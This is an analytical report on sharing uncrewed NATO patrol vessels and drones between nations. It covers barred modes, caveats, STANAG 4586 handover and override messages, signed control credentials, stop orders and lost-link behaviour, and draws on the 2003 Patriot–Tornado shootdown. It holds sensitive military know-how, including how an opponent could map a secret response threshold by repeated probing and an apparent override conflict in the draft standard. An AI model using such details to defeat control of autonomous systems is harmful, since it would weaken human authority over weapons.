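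A barred mode is a function that someone has switched off, such as releasing a weapon, following a ship or sending radar tracks to aircraft. Barring a mode works well when a government objects to the function itself, but badly when it objects only to some uses of it. Suppose a country lets its vessels follow ships to protect cables, but not to help another navy board them. The vessel does the same thing in both cases, so the country can't allow one and prevent the other by switching the function on or off. Engineers also need to check what else depends on the function, since the software that follows a ship may also help the vessel avoid hitting it.

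The third form is a required approval, where the system pauses until a named person approves the next step. This resembles the old caveat that made officers call their capitals for permission, and it keeps human judgment in the decision. It also takes time. The MiGs left Estonian airspace after 12 minutes, so an approval that took 15 would have come too late. Someone with the necessary authority must be on duty with a working link. The parties also need a rule for when no answer comes, and it should treat silence as refusal because the government has not agreed to the task.

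### Caveats that rest on judgment

In the early hours of 11 November 2026, NATO jets identified a drone near the Lithuanian city of Kaunas. The pilots held fire because the drone was over a built-up area, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). They later failed twice to destroy it, and fragments of a missile that had missed were found in Biržai district.

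A programmer could turn "do not fire over a town" into a map of built-up areas, and near Kaunas the map would have led to the same decision the pilots made. But it would not show where a missile that missed would land. According to ABC 17 News, General Grynkewich says commanders must consider the drone's location, what lies beneath it, the risk to people there and what the drone is threatening. The map covers only the first two. The threat can change the decision, because a commander might accept some risk to a suburb to stop a drone heading for a power station. A lock based on the map would prevent that shot, but a machine without the lock might fire at a harmless stray drone over the same houses.

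The caveat that pilots must see their target leaves unclear whether looking at a camera picture counts as seeing the drone, and whether a report of 95 per cent confidence from recognition software does. The government has to decide what counts, including the confidence level required, because an engineer left to choose that figure would be setting national policy.

"Do not fire unless fired upon" is even harder to apply to a machine. On a crewed ship, the exception lets people defend themselves, but an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to defend. A government might accept the loss of an empty boat to avoid a fight, or it might want the boat to shoot back to protect a crewed ship nearby. The wording does not settle which the government intends, because it was written for crewed ships, where a shot at the ship was also a shot at its crew.

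For caveats like these, it seems best to use a lock for cases where the government would always refuse, such as firing over a city centre, and have a person decide the rest. According to the Romanian Defence Ministry, the pilots of the Romanian F-16 followed procedures to identify the target, obtain approval and reduce the risk before it fired. A machine could do part of the work of identifying the target and reducing the risk, but a person with authority still needs to approve the shot.

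### Six tasks, of which three remain

Suppose NATO's orders permit the six unarmed vessels to carry out six tasks. Nations A and B each bar two of these tasks, and one task is on both lists.

| Task | Nation A, the owner | Nation B, the operator | Can the commander order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol the cable route | Permits | Permits | Yes |
| Photograph and identify ships | Permits | Permits | Yes |
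| Follow a suspect ship | Permits | Permits | Yes |
| Send tracks to aircraft for targeting | Bars | Permits | No |
| Work inside C's harbours | Permits | Bars | No |
| Block a suspect ship's path | Bars | Bars | No |

Each list bars two of the six tasks, but both include blocking, so together the caveats remove three tasks and leave three. Only two tasks would remain if the lists did not overlap, and four if they were identical. A crewed frigate from nation D could do all six if D had no caveats, so the commander needs the table to know which ship to send.

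The count can be too high. If B lets its crew follow a ship only after calling home for permission, the count is still three, but the commander can order only two of those tasks immediately. The table should mark tasks that need this permission as conditional.

Each prohibition also has to be enforced in its own way. A geofence can keep the vessels out of C's harbours, and A can switch off the function that sends tracks to aircraft. Blocking consists of ordinary steering, so there is no separate function to switch off. A and B could instead set a minimum distance for passing ahead of another ship and require approval for anything closer.

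A should put its limits in the vessels' software, which A controls, because B's crew could remove limits that existed only in the control station. B can keep its limits in the station, but they would no longer apply if another nation's crew took over the vessels from a different station.

When the commander orders a task that a national limit bars, the system should report this. If the software simply sent the vessels on another patrol, the commander would still believe that someone was watching the harbour. Saideman and Auerswald report that some senior officers in Afghanistan called unstated caveats "insidious", and a machine that failed to carry out an order without giving notice would cause the same trouble.

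Governments also change their caveats during an operation. A tighter limit should take effect as soon as the commander has had time to adjust the plan to keep the vessels safe, without the 48 hours' notice suggested for other changes in behaviour. A looser limit can wait until the crew has tested it.

### Gaps that an opponent could probe

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, argues in Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026) that an opponent might exploit such differences. Each ally builds its own rules into its systems about when they may attack, must ask a human or must stop. In a combined force, one nation's system might therefore attack a contact that another nation's would leave alone. An opponent could design a provocation that only some of the systems would answer, and learn the allies' rules from the pattern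 of responses. Oktenli also warns that an ally's machine could open fire and draw the United States into an escalation before the two governments can consult.

Fixed settings make such probing easier. Suppose the vessels approach any ship that comes within a secret distance of a cable, between zero and 1,000 metres. An opponent sends a trawler to 500 metres and learns from the response which half of the range contains the limit. Each further visit halves the range, and after seven visits the opponent knows the limit to within eight metres. A human crew would probably respond less consistently, so the same visits would reveal less.

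Some evidence suggests that Russia tests the alliance in this way. NATO officials told Jozwiak that the MiG flight over Estonia was a provocation meant to test the response, and the Tallinn think tank ICDS (2025) wrote that Russia was targeting seams in the alliance's capabilities, procedures and politics. But the seam ICDS described was the mission's peacetime character, which limited all the allied jets alike. It is plausible that an opponent will also find and use differences between two nations' machines, but these incidents do not demonstrate it.

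Oktenli's main remedy is for allies to publish national authority profiles. Each profile would state which kinds of attack a nation's systems may carry out, which conditions trigger human review, and how to recall a pending action. He also wants a common procedure for halting any coalition system.

Publication would tell an opponent much of what it would otherwise have to learn by probing. NATO's rules of engagement are not public, though Russia and others already know their principles well, according to Estonian World's *Why NATO held fire on Russian jets*. Exact thresholds would be more useful to an attacker than principles, and governments still protect the details, as Pevkur did in July. Oktenli's reasoning does not require publication. He wants coalition commanders and systems to be able to rely on each ally's rules before they work together, and a classified profile that reaches every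 commander and crew would achieve that. Allies could publish a short version without distances, times or confidence levels.

The political objection is more serious. War on the Rocks describes a caveat as a condition on which a nation agrees to contribute forces, and a government that could not set conditions might send nothing. Saideman (2009) argued that caveats reflect profound differences among allies over the use of force. A standard form would not remove those differences. Publishing a profile could also produce more caveats. Parties in a coalition government might bargain over every line, and ministers would find it harder to quietly relax a limit in practice once voters had read it.

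Profiles have one political advantage over the efforts at Riga and Brussels, because governments would only have to disclose their caveats, not give them up. That is close to the clarity Lungescu asked for. A classified profile for one system is also a smaller request than a public statement covering all of a nation's forces. For the six vessels, the profile could consist of the table of tasks, the form and location of each limit, the software version, and the post that can approve an exception.

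Some governments will not write down every limit, even for their allies. Such a government can mark a task affected by an unwritten limit as needing approval and let its operator refuse without giving a reason. The commander will not know the answer in advance, but will know to ask and can have another ship ready.

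## Passing control from one nation's operators to another's

Limits that exist only in one nation's control station do not carry over to another's, but handovers between stations are routine for uncrewed systems. One crew may launch a drone from an airfield and pass it to a second crew for the patrol, and a third may take over when the drone flies beyond the second crew's radio range.

STANAG 4586 is NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft. A STANAG, or standardization agreement, records that members will implement a common standard in whole or in part. The rules below come from a draft of Edition 3, the openly published text. SAI Global's *STANAG 4586* (2017) lists a version dated 4 May 2017 as current, and driftsys' *STANAG-4586* identifies the 2017 version as Edition 4. Message numbers and details may differ between the two editions, so engineers should work from the current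 text.

Suppose A adds a surveillance drone to its six patrol vessels. A's crew launches the drone from an airfield, and B's crew, working from B's shore station, then flies it along the cable route.

### From a commander's order to the drone

The NATO maritime commander wants a photograph of a freighter that has slowed down above the cable. Under the design in NATO's draft, the order reaches the drone in five steps:

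1. The commander's information system sends the task to B's control station in a standard message format.
2. B's operator uses the station's core software to plan a route, marking the points where the drone should turn, circle or use its camera.
3. The station turns the plan into standard messages, which have the same form for every type of drone.
4. A vehicle-specific module translates those messages into commands that A's drone understands.
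5. A radio link carries the commands to the drone and brings its reports back.

The module allows one station to fly many types of drone. It can run aboard the drone, on the ground or partly in each, and the drone's manufacturer would generally supply it. If any of it runs on the ground, B may have to install and test A's module before B's station can fly the drone. Until then, a transfer of authority is of little use to B's crew.

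The module also supplies screens for functions that the standard messages do not cover. B's operator might see a general warning light for a fault in engine 2, then click to open a detailed page designed for that type of drone. The station can display the page but cannot interpret it, so the operator has to, yet the draft sets no level of training for operators.

An operator can also give the drone a goal with conditions attached, for example to start filming between ten and twenty seconds after it passes a certain point. The module returns a code for each condition, such as success, a lack of time or resources, or a breach of an area limit. The drone performs the activity only if it can meet every condition. A commander needs similar notice when a national caveat bars a task, but the draft has no code for "the owner forbids this". A could use the "vehicle specific failure" code if it tells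 B's crew what the code means.

### Five levels of interoperability

The standard describes what a control station can do with another unit's drone in five levels.

| Level | What the station can do | With A's drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | The maritime headquarters gets photographs through B's station |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the drone | A nearby frigate picks up the video |
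| 3 | Control or monitor the payload, meaning the equipment the drone carries | An air commander's staff points the radar |
| 4 | Control or monitor the drone, except for launch and recovery | B's crew flies the patrol |
| 5 | Control or monitor launch and recovery | A's crew works from the airfield |

In Edition 3 the levels are independent of one another, so a station with level 4 may not have level 3. Three nations could each control a different part of the drone at the same time. An air commander's staff could easily point the radar while B flies the drone, even where that is unlawful because of the limit on separate employment of a unit's parts.

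The levels do not correspond to NATO's degrees of authority, although the two look similar. An operator can have level 4 without any command authority, and a commander with operational command of the drone may have no access to its controls. An agreement that gives B "level 4" therefore describes B's equipment but does not establish who may give orders to B's crew.

Each level also combines powers that an owner may want to keep separate. The draft places its weapons commands at level 3, because it counts weapons as payload. Level 4 covers steering and the engine, but also ending the flight and erasing the drone's encryption keys. Even if A has kept for itself the right to destroy its property, B's crew will still have the commands to do it. The draft allows a module to report that it does not support a particular message, so A could leave out the command to erase keys. Leaving out the command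 to end a flight would be harder to justify, because B may need it to protect people on the ground.

The draft has no standard messages for level 5 because launch and recovery vary too much between aircraft. They depend instead on the vehicle-specific module or on private messages that the manufacturer defines. B might fly A's drone for twenty hours but be unable to land it. If A recalled its airfield crew during the patrol, B would need another crew that could recover that type of drone.

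### A handover, message by message

NATO's draft defines two kinds of handover. "Aircraft handover" passes control from one "controlling authority" to another, but the draft's list of definitions does not define that term. "Handover" alone passes control of a drone or its payload from one control station to another, or transfers control of the data link. The messages carry out this second kind.

The hardest case technically is a drone with a single directional antenna, which has to turn from one ground antenna to the other. The draft's rules for each message suggest this order:

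1. B's station asks which drones it could control. The module answers if it recognizes B's station as authorized.
2. A's station sends a release for level 4 and tells the module to wait for new radio settings.
3. A's station sends the settings, which include the identity of B's station, the frequencies, the position of B's antenna and a time limit. A time limit of zero cancels the change.
4. B's station requests control at level 4.
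5. The module grants or refuses the request, and states the level and whether it covers control or only monitoring.
6. When a station asks, the module reports whether the handover is in progress, successful or failed. It also sends the drone's identity, including its owning nation and tail number, so that B's crew can check that it has the right aircraft.

Operators transfer control mainly through message 1, the "authorisation request", which has settings for request, release, override and a general search. The draft allows two seconds between the operator's input and the message leaving the station, so the exchange could be over before a duty officer could make a phone call.

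There may be a moment between the release and the grant when neither crew can steer the drone. The status report will show that the handover is in progress, but it does not assign responsibility for a collision during that time. A and B can close this gap with a spoken procedure in which A's crew remains responsible until B's crew confirms it has control. If both stations lose contact, the drone follows its lost-link settings.

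Two stations that share a standard may still follow different handover procedures. The U.S. Army (2026) builds its own messages on STANAG 4586 and has added a "more robust handover process" that allows one-to-many interactions between platforms. It restricts those specifications to recipients eligible for export-controlled material. An ally whose station follows only the NATO text should test a handover with an American drone before relying on it.

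### Taking control by override

A station can also take a drone from another station without that station's consent by setting its request to "override". This is useful if an operator collapses, an enemy captures a station, or a crew fails to notice that its drone is approaching an airliner. However, a crew that loses the drone mid-turn may not understand what happened, and the new crew may not know why the drone was turning.

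The draft reduces that risk by letting stations listen to the module's replies to other stations, so B can see that A already has the drone before trying to take it. But the request has no field for rank or ownership, so an override from the nation that bought the drone looks the same as one from a neighbour.

The draft's request rules and reply rules appear to conflict when both stations use override. Under the request rules, the station in control loses the drone only if it is not asserting override itself. Under the reply rules, the module refuses a second station unless that station commands an override, with no exception for when the first station is also asserting override. If B takes A's drone by override and leaves the setting on, the request rules prevent A from taking it back by override. The reply rules allow A to take it back, and B can then take it again.

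A and B should ask the manufacturer which rule the module follows, then test it before the transfer of authority. They should also limit override to named posts. A sensible arrangement would let A's duty officer override at any time and B's crew only to prevent an accident, with a spoken warning first if there is time.

Taking over a payload is simpler, because the station that controls the drone can do it with an ordinary request. If an air commander's staff is pointing the radar under level 3 control, B's crew can take the radar back at any time. An air commander who depends on that radar needs B to promise notice, because nothing in the equipment prevents B's crew from taking it back without warning.

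### Who may approve a handover

Levels 3 to 5 of the standard rely on a concept of operations, meaning an agreed way of working, in which a unit other than the responsible one operates the drone or its payload. NATO's draft does not define that concept. It also warns that compliance makes interoperability possible but does not by itself achieve it. An excerpt of the standard on GlobalSpec repeats the warning.

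This division of labour is reasonable because engineers from many nations can agree on a message format, and each operation can then add its own rules on command. However, planners may mistake a successful connection for proof that the crew has permission.

Nothing in the authorisation request would correct that mistake. Its fields cover the drone, data link, station, level and payload type, but not the order, commander or approving nation. The station's identity number begins with a code for the country that assigned it, such as 26 for the United Kingdom or 27 for the United States, or with 1 for assets NATO owns. The crew may come from another country, and the number doesn't show whether the crew's government has agreed to the flight.

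The module's reply to a general search depends on whether the station is "authorised", which implies that someone has drawn up a list of authorised stations, but the rules for the reply do not specify who. In a lending arrangement, A should draw up the list, because the list determines whose crews can reach A's property.

A harder question is whether the NATO commander may order a handover that A did not foresee. Suppose B's crew needs rest, and nation D has a suitable control station on a ship nearby. The commander, who has operational control of the drone and both crews, tells B to pass the drone to D. The commander can argue that this falls within the mission because the drone keeps its task and only the crew changes. A can reply that it lent the drone for B to fly, that it trained B's crew, and that D's station may lack the limits B has built into its own.

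NATO's definitions do not settle the matter. A has the better argument when D's crew has never flown this type of drone, because the choice of crew affects safety and which law applies. Once A has approved D's crew, A has little reason to decide when each handover happens. D must also have placed its crew under the same commander. Otherwise the drone would continue its patrol with a crew outside NATO's chain of command.

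The parties can settle most of these points in one table, attached to the technical arrangement.

| Station | Access to the drone | Who approves a handover to it | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's airfield station | Control at levels 4 and 5 | A's duty officer | At any time |
| B's shore station | Control at levels 3 and 4 | The NATO maritime commander | To prevent an accident |
| D's ship | Control at level 4, once A has approved the crew | The NATO maritime commander, who informs A | None |
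| Air commander's staff | Monitoring at level 3 | B's crew | None |

Other military guidance also treats technical standards as only part of interoperability. MCDC's *Multinational Multi-Domain Command and Control Interoperability* counts "exercising authorities" together as part of interoperability. Of the 34 actions it lists, 15 concern technology and 19 concern structures, people and processes.

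### Vehicles that share out tasks among themselves

STANAG 4586 covers aircraft, and NATO has been developing STANAG 4817 for uncrewed vehicles in several domains, such as air and sea. According to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025), STANAG 4817 began as a standard for exchanges between high-level command systems and grew to include reports from vehicles and tasks for them. In October 2025 it was in the final stages of development and might then be ratified. An arrangement that relies on the standard should name the version, because NATO was still revising it between exercises that year.

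STANAG 4817 also changes how tasks reach a vehicle. *Workshop*, a workshop description from the Belgian Royal Military Academy (RMA), calls the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer (CATL) the "backbone" of the standard. CATL lets different types of uncrewed vehicle work together when communications are poor and spreads decisions across the team. It is most relevant underwater, where radio hardly works and vehicles rely on slow acoustic signals.

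Institutes from ten countries, including Australia, France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, have tried CATL with NATO's maritime research centre. *Experimental Demonstrations of CATL, the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer* (Munafo, 2023) reports simulated and real experiments in hunting mines, tracking submarines and rescuing submarine crews. Vehicles from different nations exchanged information and cooperated. This is good evidence that the method is feasible, though research institutes can agree on a joint experiment much more easily than governments can agree on a joint operation.

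Software can share out tasks in several ways. In a simple auction, one vehicle announces a task, the others reply with the time they would need, and the fastest gets it. Suppose one of A's vessels detects a strange noise near the cable. Another of A's vessels could get there in 20 minutes, and an underwater vehicle from nation D could get there in eight. D's vehicle wins the auction and goes without an order from any officer.

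Only people hold command authority, so A's vessel has none over D's vehicle. The task is lawful only if it carries out an earlier order from a person with authority over D's vehicle. If both nations have placed their vehicles under the maritime commander to watch the cable, the order to watch it covers the investigation, and the auction has only divided the work. If D's vehicle was mapping the seabed under D's own admiral, no order covers the investigation, and the auction has diverted the vehicle from its assigned mission simply because it could process A's message.

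The authority to task a group of such vehicles therefore has two parts. The commander sets the mission, and someone else may set the rules by which the vehicles divide it. NATO's degrees of authority include no term for the second power, which can determine whose vehicles face the most danger. An auction that scores bids only on speed will assign most of the risks to the nation with the fastest vehicles, while one that also counts the cost of a lost vehicle will assign them to the nation with the cheapest. Governments could leave this decision to a programmer without noticing, even though they would argue for weeks over whose ships go first.

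The maritime commander should approve those rules before the patrol, and each owning nation should be able to see them. Three technical conditions would keep the exchange within human orders:

- Every task message carries the number of the order it comes from.
- A vehicle accepts tasks only from vehicles under the same commander and on the same mission.
- A vehicle does not bid for a task that its owner or operator has barred.

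Requiring a person to approve each exchange would give tighter control, but it would defeat the purpose of CATL underwater, where a vehicle may be unable to communicate for hours. Approving the rules in advance seems enough for investigating a noise. A task that could lead to an attack should wait for a person's approval, even if the group loses track of the contact as a result.

### What the trials have tested

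The reported trials with the most connections took place off Portugal in September 2025, during the exercises REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger. NATO's Maritime Command ran Dynamic Messenger immediately after REPMUS to test the use of uncrewed systems in NATO operations. CMRE provided the network for both exercises and connected more than 200 platforms and sensors, which together produced several thousand messages a minute.

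In three events during Dynamic Messenger, CMRE tested the version of STANAG 4817 that had come out of a NATO network exercise earlier that year. Every autonomous system in the area sent its position, course, speed and contacts to NATO's command systems. Allied staff with access to a database could then see the same data there.

This was a demanding test of reporting. Commanders could see vehicles from many sources in one picture, which they need before they can direct them. CMRE says the network also supported command-and-control connections, but the data it describes in detail are reports. It does not describe one nation's crew taking over another nation's vehicle, or say how many tasks were sent across national lines. The figure of 200 includes sensors, so it is not a count of vehicles that NATO could task.

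AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, tested remote control between countries in October 2024, during the exercise Autonomous Warrior. Operators in the United States controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay on Australia's east coast, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence.

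The trial showed that control can work in both directions over thousands of kilometres. The department does not give the number of vehicles, the level of control or how long a handover took. The partners had agreed to the exchange beforehand, but in a real operation, an American operator might receive an order that Australia's government had forbidden for its vehicles. Even with a good connection, the operator might not know whom to obey.

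During exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, Australia held mission control of an extra-large British underwater vehicle in the United Kingdom, then passed control back to Britain from Jervis Bay (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). This is the clearest public example of a handover between nations. It is also the easiest kind to authorize, because control returned to the vehicle's owner, which had never given up full command. Passing control to an American crew would have required Britain's consent as well as a radio link.

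The announcement does not define "mission control". It could mean steering the vehicle, or only changing its plan while a British crew could still intervene. An agreement that uses the term should define it.

At the same exercise, the three partners and Japan used underwater sound to give tasks to an uncrewed vehicle that radio could not reach. Elsewhere in Talisman Sabre, a military headquarters directed simulated strikes by autonomous aircraft, vehicles and vessels against an amphibious landing. This arrangement is closer to a real chain of command than a remote-control demonstration is, but the department does not say which nation's officers could have refused a strike.

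In late 2025, more than 200 military personnel, scientists and industry staff tested around 30 "next-generation capabilities" off Australia's east coast. The setting was more realistic, and companies had to adapt their equipment to difficult conditions. "Capabilities" may include software and sensors as well as vehicles, so it is unclear from this figure how many systems the partners could hand to one another.

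Organizers could test authority in such exercises by scripting a dispute. They could give two crews different national limits, order a handover that one government has told its officer to refuse, and measure how long the staff takes to resolve the conflict. They could also have an owner demand its vehicle back in the middle of a task. Both tests would use equipment the partners already have, and the partners would probably learn more about a coalition operation from them than from another long-distance connection.

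### Signed permissions for control

Messages in the draft of STANAG 4586 identify a station by its number and can include a checksum, a simple sum of the message's bytes that reveals transmission errors. An impostor could copy the number and calculate the checksum. Encrypting the radio link has to prevent this, and the draft leaves that encryption to other work. Even on a secure link, the receiver can tell only that the sender has the right key, and B may still have a valid key a week after A has withdrawn its permission.

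*Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems* describes INTERACT, a European project that worked on the controlled handover of vehicles between stations. It also envisages a common data link with standardized security. Such a link would make the connection easier to trust, but the vehicle would still need a way to check that its owner had approved the new crew.

A cryptographic credential could provide that check. It is a short digital statement that its issuer signs with a secret key and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. Computer networks already use chains of such statements to pass on limited permissions. For A's drone, a chain could work as follows:

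1. A stores its public key in the drone before the transfer of authority.
2. A signs a credential for the NATO maritime commander. It covers control at levels 3 and 4, over the cable route, until the end of the six months.
3. The commander signs a narrower one for B's station, covering the same levels for one week.
4. B's station sends both credentials with its request for control and signs the request with its own key.
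5. The drone checks every signature, the dates, the area and the level, and then grants or refuses control.

The drone would reject any credential that grants more authority than the one it was issued under. This matches NATO's rule that commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received, and it would let a machine check the limits of function, time and place in a transfer letter. The chain of credentials would also record who approved each handover, which investigators would want to know after an accident.

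Adding credentials to existing equipment would take some work. The draft limits a message to 528 bytes. An Ed25519 signature, a common modern type, takes 64 bytes, so a short chain of credentials would fit. Signatures under ML-DSA, an American standard designed to resist quantum computers, take at least 2,420 bytes, which is too long for one message. The draft has a field for splitting long messages but does not use it, so engineers would have to send an ML-DSA credential another way or load it before the flight.

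Withdrawing a credential is harder than issuing one, because a cancellation sent by A may not reach the drone. Short expiry times solve that problem, but a crew could then lose its right to steer mid-patrol if jamming delayed the renewal. A week might suit a drone that lands every day. An underwater vehicle that stays down for ten days would need a longer period, and A would have to accept that a crew it no longer trusted might keep control until the credential expired.

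A credential also doesn't show whether a particular order is wise or lawful. B's station could hold a valid chain of signatures and still receive an order that breaches B's caveats. The check can also do harm if it locks out a friendly crew that is trying to help. For example, B's station might lose power when the only ship within range is D's, which has no credential. A could prepare for this by issuing every approved station an emergency credential that only allows it to send the drone home.

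## Stopping a shared system during an operation

An order to "stop" an uncrewed vessel can mean anything from holding its fire to sinking it. NATO's governability principle does not define these meanings, so nations that share a system need to define them themselves. Suppose the NATO maritime commander tells B's crew to stop A's six patrol vessels. If the crew cuts the engines, the vessels will drift beside a busy shipping lane, though the commander may only have wanted the vessels to leave a freighter alone.

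### Six kinds of stop

The third column below is an interpretation of NATO's degrees of authority, and an agreement should state these powers outright.

| Stop | What the system does | Who may order it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Keeps moving and watching but releases no weapon | The operator, or any commander above the operator | An order that arrives before the launch |
| Abort the task | Drops its task and waits | A holder of tactical command or higher; the operator in an emergency | A way to clear the plan, and a safe place to wait |
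| Recall | Returns to base | The NATO commander; the owning nation, by withdrawing its force | A route home, enough fuel, and a crew that can land or dock it |
| Hand back to manual control | Follows an operator's steering | The operator, or any commander above the operator | A fast, steady link and an operator who is free to steer |
| Shut down | Stops its engine | The operator in an emergency; otherwise the NATO commander, within limits the owner has agreed | An engine command, and someone to collect the vehicle |
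| Destroy | Ends its flight or sinks | The owning nation; the operator only with the owner's consent, which may come in advance | A termination device with a guard against accidents |

An order to hold fire is usually the most urgent kind of stop, and automation can leave very little time to give it. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes missile defences that can respond on their own once every subsystem reports that it is ready. With such a system, the order to hold fire has to be in place before the attack begins.

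The owning nation's right to withdraw its force is the firmest legal basis for stopping a shared system, but probably the slowest to use. B's crew still controls the vessels, so A has to get an order to that crew specifying whether the vessels should finish their task, wait or sail home.

NATO's draft of STANAG 4586 defines several of these stops as separate messages that the operator can send to the surveillance drone A added to the patrol. The operator can make the drone circle, fly a racetrack or figure of eight, or hover if it can. One manual mode disengages the autopilot, while another leaves it on and lets the operator override it. Ending the flight takes two messages, one to arm the termination system and one to execute. This protects against an accidental command but not against a bad decision, because the same operator can send both. The draft leaves the termination method to the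 manufacturer, so one drone might deploy a parachute while another shuts off its engine.

Only a station that controls the drone can send these flight commands. Unless engineers add a separate stop channel, A's duty officer or the NATO commander can stop the drone only by taking it over from another station or, more likely, by calling B's crew.

The parties also have to decide who may restart a system. Suppose B's crew stops a vessel because they suspect a steering fault, and the commander orders the vessel back to work. A cautious rule would keep the stop in force until the party that ordered it lifts it, but would set a time limit on stops based only on suspicion.

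### When the link fails

A system that has lost its radio link cannot receive any of these orders. It follows its preloaded instructions, so whoever chose them has already decided whether it will stop.

In NATO's draft, planners choose "rules of safety" before the flight and decide how much priority an emergency gets over the mission. For each point on the route, they can enter two alternative points for the drone to fly to if a contingency forces it to abandon the mission. If the entry is zero, the drone carries on as planned. A planner who leaves the zero there, which may look like an empty box on the screen, has decided that nobody will be able to stop the drone if it loses its link.

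Lost-link behaviour varies by vehicle. The DeltaQuad Evo Tactical, a military drone, continues its mission by default if it loses contact, because its users expect it to go silent when they switch on its stealth setting, according to DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. The manual also warns that if the pilot pauses the drone in mid-flight with the lost-link response disabled and the link then breaks, the drone stays in that holding mode and the pilot cannot give it new commands. A crew that pauses a borrowed drone as a precaution could lose it this way.

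Such differences also affect people outside the operation. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project for the research organization MITRE, pointed out that manufacturers and operators used different lost-link procedures, making it harder for air traffic controllers to predict where a drone would go. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, later ran a simulation with controllers and suggested that they be told about a lost link within two minutes, and that the drone not turn for at least four minutes after they receive its route.

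For the six vessels, A and B could agree on a sequence like this:

1. As soon as the link fails, each vessel stops following other ships, slows down and keeps avoiding collisions.
2. After two minutes, it moves to a waiting area outside the shipping lane. By then B's crew has told the commander, A and nation C's traffic authorities.
3. After 30 minutes, it sails home by a route that all of them already have.

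The main objection is that an enemy could then clear the patrol area just by jamming the link. If the vessels carried on instead, jamming would achieve less, but any fault in the link would leave nobody able to stop them. For unarmed vessels near civilian ships, losing the patrol for a few hours seems the smaller harm. An armed system should normally lose its permission to fire when the link is lost. Governments may want an exception for self-defence, but they should make it openly, because it lets a machine or an isolated crew use force when nobody else can intervene.

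A stop order can also arrive late. If B's crew sends one while the link is down and the network delivers it 20 minutes later, the vessel might stop in the middle of the lane it is crossing to get home. NATO's draft recommends a time stamp in every message but does not require one. A stop order should carry both a time stamp and an expiry time.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery is a crewed air-defence unit, but its computer identifies targets, and its crew had weak links to headquarters that night. The case is therefore closely relevant to the question of who can stop an automated weapon in a coalition.

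The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment signalled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly but got no reply, because the Tornado's identification system had a fault unknown to its crew. The Patriot crew then launched, in line with their rules of engagement for self-defence.

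A person therefore decided to fire, but relied on a computer's mistaken identification. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

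The crew had too little time to call a national capital before deciding, though the sources disagree on how long they had. The inquiry put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on how operators worked with the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure seems better founded, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley gives the shorter figure in passing. The two may also have counted from different moments.

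Several people had some authority to intervene:

- **The Patriot crew** could have waited. The inquiry concluded that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- **The battalion headquarters** was the battery's closest superior. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.
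- **Two higher commands** had authority over the battery. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's batteries. Either could presumably have ordered it to hold fire, but someone there would have had to notice the mistake within a minute.
- **The senior British officer**, at the headquarters in Qatar, led Britain's contingent. British command gave that officer no power to stop an American battery.

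The crew could have stopped the launch in time but had the poorest picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought a fuller picture would likely have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft whose identification system had failed. A stop arrangement therefore has to give the person who holds the control the information needed to decide when to use it. For the six vessels, the duty officer in A should see the same chart as B's crew. An officer who hears only that "vessel four is behaving oddly" will probably defer to whoever is at the screen.

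Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry had found several contributory factors, including broad criteria in the Patriot computer and rules of engagement that were not robust enough. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and reflected what Iraq was known to have. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications were poor. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken into account the Patriot batteries' locations and missile range.

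After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an identification check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of identification failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted changes to Patriot software, displays and training to give operators more control. The US Army rewrote the software and tried out a battalion-level fire coordination centre, which might take over the decision to fire from the two people in each battery's control van.

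These changes did not solve the problem quickly. According to Hawley, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test of the new software. Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance. Allies should therefore ask how any new stop function or procedure performed in tests with ordinary crews.

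### Three ways to share the power to stop

The power to stop the vessels could rest with the owner alone, with each of Nation A, Nation B and the NATO commander separately, or with any two of the three acting together. For illustration, this comparison assumes that each holder of the power has a 0.8 probability of being reachable in time when a stop is necessary, and wrongly orders a stop on 2 per cent of missions that do not need one. It also assumes that the holders' failures are independent.

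| Design | Timely stop | False stop | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner | 80% | 2% | A costly system whose owner keeps an expert on duty day and night |
| Any of the three | 99.2% | 5.9% | A danger to life, and a stop that is easy to reverse |
| Two of the three | 89.6% | 0.12% | A stop that is hard to reverse, or that would leave others undefended |

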